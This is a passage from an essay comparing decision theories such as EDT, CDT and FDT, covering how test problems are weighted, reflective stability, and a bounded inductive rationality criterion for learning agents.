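which means that the probability must be above 9.9%. If rays hit one agent in a million, she has to think that her chance of choosing the $100 is below about nine in a million. An EDT agent with a more open mind takes the $100 and loses nothing. But an agent who starts out with the strange expectation will confirm it, because she really does take the $100 only when a ray hits her.

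Ignoring the rays themselves, which are very rare, this agent gets $99 less than a CDT agent. In Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, EDT earns $990,000 and CDT $11,000, a difference of $979,000. Suppose a fraction *q* of the problems on a list are Newcomb problems and the rest are Cosmic Ray Problems. EDT comes out ahead if

*q* × $979,000 > (1 − *q*) × $99

or *q* > 99/979,099. About one Newcomb problem in every 9,900 problems is enough. A list with 9,000 Cosmic Ray Problems and one Newcomb problem would make EDT look better, although its followers did worse in all the others.

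The threshold depends heavily on details that seem incidental:

| Change to the calculation | Share of Newcomb problems at which EDT overtakes CDT |
|---|---|
| None | About 1 in 9,900 |
| Only a tenth of EDT agents expect to take the $1 | About 1 in 98,900 |
| The predictor is right 60% of the time | About 1 in 2,000 |
| All the Cosmic Ray amounts are 10,000 times larger | Just over half |
| The predictor uses only traits that a change of theory wouldn't affect | None |

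In the bottom row, we use Sjölander's measure and imagine everybody switching theories. CDT then earns $1,000 more in each Newcomb problem as well, so it wins whatever the mixture of problems.

Scoring each problem from 0 for its worst option to 1 for its best would stop large prizes from dominating the comparison, but the result would then depend on options that nobody takes. EDT would gain a point in each Newcomb problem and lose one in each Cosmic Ray Problem, so it would come out level if half the problems were Newcomb problems. If we add the option of paying $9,900 for nothing to the Cosmic Ray Problem, the range from worst to best grows to $10,000, and EDT's loss of $99 shrinks to about a hundredth of a point. EDT then comes out level if only one problem in 102 is a Newcomb problem.

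No choice of weights can hurt FDT in this mixture, since it matches CDT in one problem and EDT in the other. Weights can change the ranking of two theories only if each does better than the other on some problem. FDT's ranking depends more on whether the list includes cases like Bomb or Schwarz's story about parenthood.

Weights can also change what FDT recommends. A comment on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* describes a small Newcomb problem with prizes of $1 and $1,000, plus a second game that pays $1 billion to anyone whose simulated self took both boxes in the small one. FDT recommends taking one box if the small problem is the only one. But an FDT agent who might be the simulation, and who cares equally about both games, takes both boxes if she expects the second game more than about once in a million times. A tester therefore has to tell the agents which problems are on the list and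 how common each is. One commenter on *How can we compare decision theories?* thinks a similar feature of UDT is a serious flaw, and would like a theory that needs only a description of the current problem.

### Where the weights could come from

The most natural proposal is to weight problems by how often agents will meet them. drnickbone ended his post by asking whether his scenarios were fair and whether agents were more likely to meet Newcomb's problem than scenarios like his. Wei Dai replied that the second question was better, because what matters is which problems we and our agents will actually face. Dai added that we may know more about this later, which is a reason not to commit to a formal decision theory yet.

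People disagree about how common each problem is, which makes it difficult to choose a fair set. In the discussion of *How can we compare decision theories?*, one participant wanted the theory that does best under the true distribution of futures. Another answered that no true distribution exists, because probabilities depend on what somebody knows. They also disagreed about Newcomb's problem. One said that anyone who seemed to be facing it should suspect a hoax, and that a theory might reasonably do badly on it to do better on common problems. Another said that weak versions of it are very common, since people constantly treat us according to what they think we would do. If Neal is right about voting and the prisoner's dilemma, fewer cases would count as versions of it. How common a problem is may also depend on which theory people adopt, because those who follow a theory that loses money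 to sellers attract more sellers.

Someone who can't estimate the frequencies might compare worst cases instead, as Aryal and colleagues do for their learners when there are no grounds for assigning probabilities. For decision theories, the result depends on how the worst case is measured. In our pair of problems, CDT has the better lowest average, $100 compared with EDT's $1. But EDT has the smaller worst regret, because it never falls short of CDT by more than $99, while CDT falls short of EDT by $979,000. Greene mentions minimising regret as a rule for situations where the probabilities are unknown, and says nobody should insist on it when they are known. Diagonal scenarios would make either approach nearly useless, because their builders can make the missed prize as large as they like.

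Even if each class of problems gets equal weight, the result still depends on how we draw the boundaries between classes. Suppose we award one point per class to whichever of EDT and CDT does better. With one class for misleading correlations and one for predictors of a single act, they tie. EDT wins two to one if we put Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus in separate classes, and CDT wins by the same score if we instead separate the smoking lesion from XOR blackmail.

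Of these methods, only weighting by expected frequency answers a question that someone choosing a theory would have. Since we know so little about the frequencies, a comparison should include the frequency at which each class would change the ranking. A reader who thinks Newcomb problems are rarer than one in 9,900 can then draw a different conclusion from the same results.

### Rules for the comparison

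Some rules for designing a comparison come from the literature, and others are inferences from the difficulties that earlier comparisons ran into:

| Rule | Basis |
|---|---|
| Say what is measured, and whether the test varies acts or theories | Sjölander and Greene |
| Make the agents' beliefs match the real chances | Greene; Yudkowsky and Soares |
| Don't pay agents for the theory they follow | Greene; Yudkowsky and Soares |
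| For limited agents, fix the problems, their abilities and the time allowed | Greene |
| Match a game built against one theory with a game built against its rival | Yudkowsky and Soares, who have no general method |
| State what agents expect themselves to do | Inference from the Cosmic Ray Problem |
| Count reworded versions of a case once | Inference from Ahmed's criticism of Egan's cases |
| Fix the cases, weights and scoring before working out the results | Inference |
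| Report each class separately, with the weights that would change the order | Inference |

Fixing everything in advance extends Greene's comparison between decision theorists and pharmacologists, since drug researchers often register what they will measure before a trial starts. It works less well for thought experiments, because anyone who knows the theories can work out most of the results while choosing the cases. A list can therefore be biased even if its author never changes it. It might help to have supporters of each theory contribute an equal number of cases, or to have a program draw the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at random, as Topper's did for the transparent Newcomb problem, though somebody would still have to choose the ranges.

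### Would the theory replace itself?

Some criteria seem to avoid the need for a list of test problems. One is reflective stability, which means that a theory never advises its followers to replace it with another. In mechanical blackmail, CDT and EDT agents would pay to bind themselves to refuse. An FDT agent doesn't need to, because she refuses anyway, and she wouldn't want to switch to CDT even after receiving the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT is, as far as they know, reflectively stable in fair problems.

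That qualification means we still need a list of problems, because whether an agent wants to change depends on which problems she expects. In *Problematic Problems for TDT*, drnickbone asked whether a TDT agent who expected such problems would want to turn herself into a CDT agent. One reader said no, because the simulated agent would make the same change and take both boxes, leaving the real one with $1,000. But if the predictor simulated a TDT agent who couldn't change, the real agent would gain $1,000 by switching. So whether TDT is stable depends on exactly what the predictor simulates.

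FDT may have a similar difficulty with people who read faces. Another commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* suggests that an FDT agent in the desert would pay $50 to believe for a while that she was going to pay the driver $100. She would be changing a belief rather than her decision theory, but she would have the same motive as a CDT agent who wants to bind herself.

Another weakness of the reflective stability test is that the agent uses the theory itself to decide whether to keep it, so a bad theory can pass. Alphabetical decision theory, which picks the option that comes first in the alphabet, passes if the options are "keep" and "replace" but fails if they are "abandon" and "keep". A causal theorist can also deny that instability is a fault. A CDT agent who adopts a one-boxing rule before the forecast is still following CDT, because the change will cause the predictor to put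 in the million. After the forecast, the change can no longer have that effect.

### Learning which promises to believe

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, offer a criterion for agents who face a long series of decisions and can't do every calculation. In each round, the agent picks an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. She also has a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. She counts as rational if she meets two conditions:

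- No overestimation: in the long run, her estimates are on average no higher than her rewards.
- Coverage: if a hypothesis keeps promising more than she estimates, she must keep testing it by taking the option it recommends. She may go on rejecting it only if the total of (reward − promise) over those tests falls without limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that a program can meet both conditions by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the wealth it has left. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money, though small regular allowances let it bid again.

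They prove that if an option can be shown to yield at least a certain reward in each round, and the agent can find it easily, her average reward will eventually be at least that high. Suppose a safe option always yields ½, and another yields 1 if her own program chooses the safe option in this situation and 0 otherwise. An agent who knew everything would contradict herself, because if she knew she would take the safe option, the other would be worth 1 and she would take that instead. But the hypothesis "take the safe option and expect ½" always predicts the reward correctly, so she can reject it only a limited number of times and ends up taking the safe option in almost every round.

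By the same theorem, such agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and Oesterheld and colleagues say that the agents generally choose as EDT recommends. The agents can also learn to bet sensibly on digits of π that they can't calculate. If they can't predict those digits, they learn to value a bet on such a digit at ½.

These guarantees don't require weights for Newcomb's problem or the smoking lesion, but they depend on other choices. Someone has to choose the set of hypotheses, and if it contains everything computable within some time limit, the agent needs more time than that. The guarantees concern averages over an endless series, so she can make any finite number of mistakes, and they are no guide for someone who meets Newcomb's predictor once. They also count only the reward in the current round and leave out how a choice affects later rounds.

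The criterion also determines how to score a diagonal scenario. Oesterheld and colleagues deliberately leave the rewards of untaken options undefined. In the example with the safe option, a rival could take the other option and earn 1, because that option's value depends on the first agent's program. This doesn't count against the first agent, because she only has to earn her ½. A critic who thinks missed gains matter would have to reject the criterion itself, not just its application to this case.

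In an older proposal, Stuart Russell and colleagues call a program boundedly optimal if it is the best in some limited set of programs. This moves the decision from the agent to her designer. Which program is best depends on the problems it will face, so the designer still needs weights for those problems.

When two of Oesterheld and colleagues' agents play each other, the criterion allows them to settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each agent more than it could guarantee itself. With the points from Axelrod's tournaments, a pair would count as rational whether they cooperated and got 3 each per round or defected nearly all the time and got barely more than 1.
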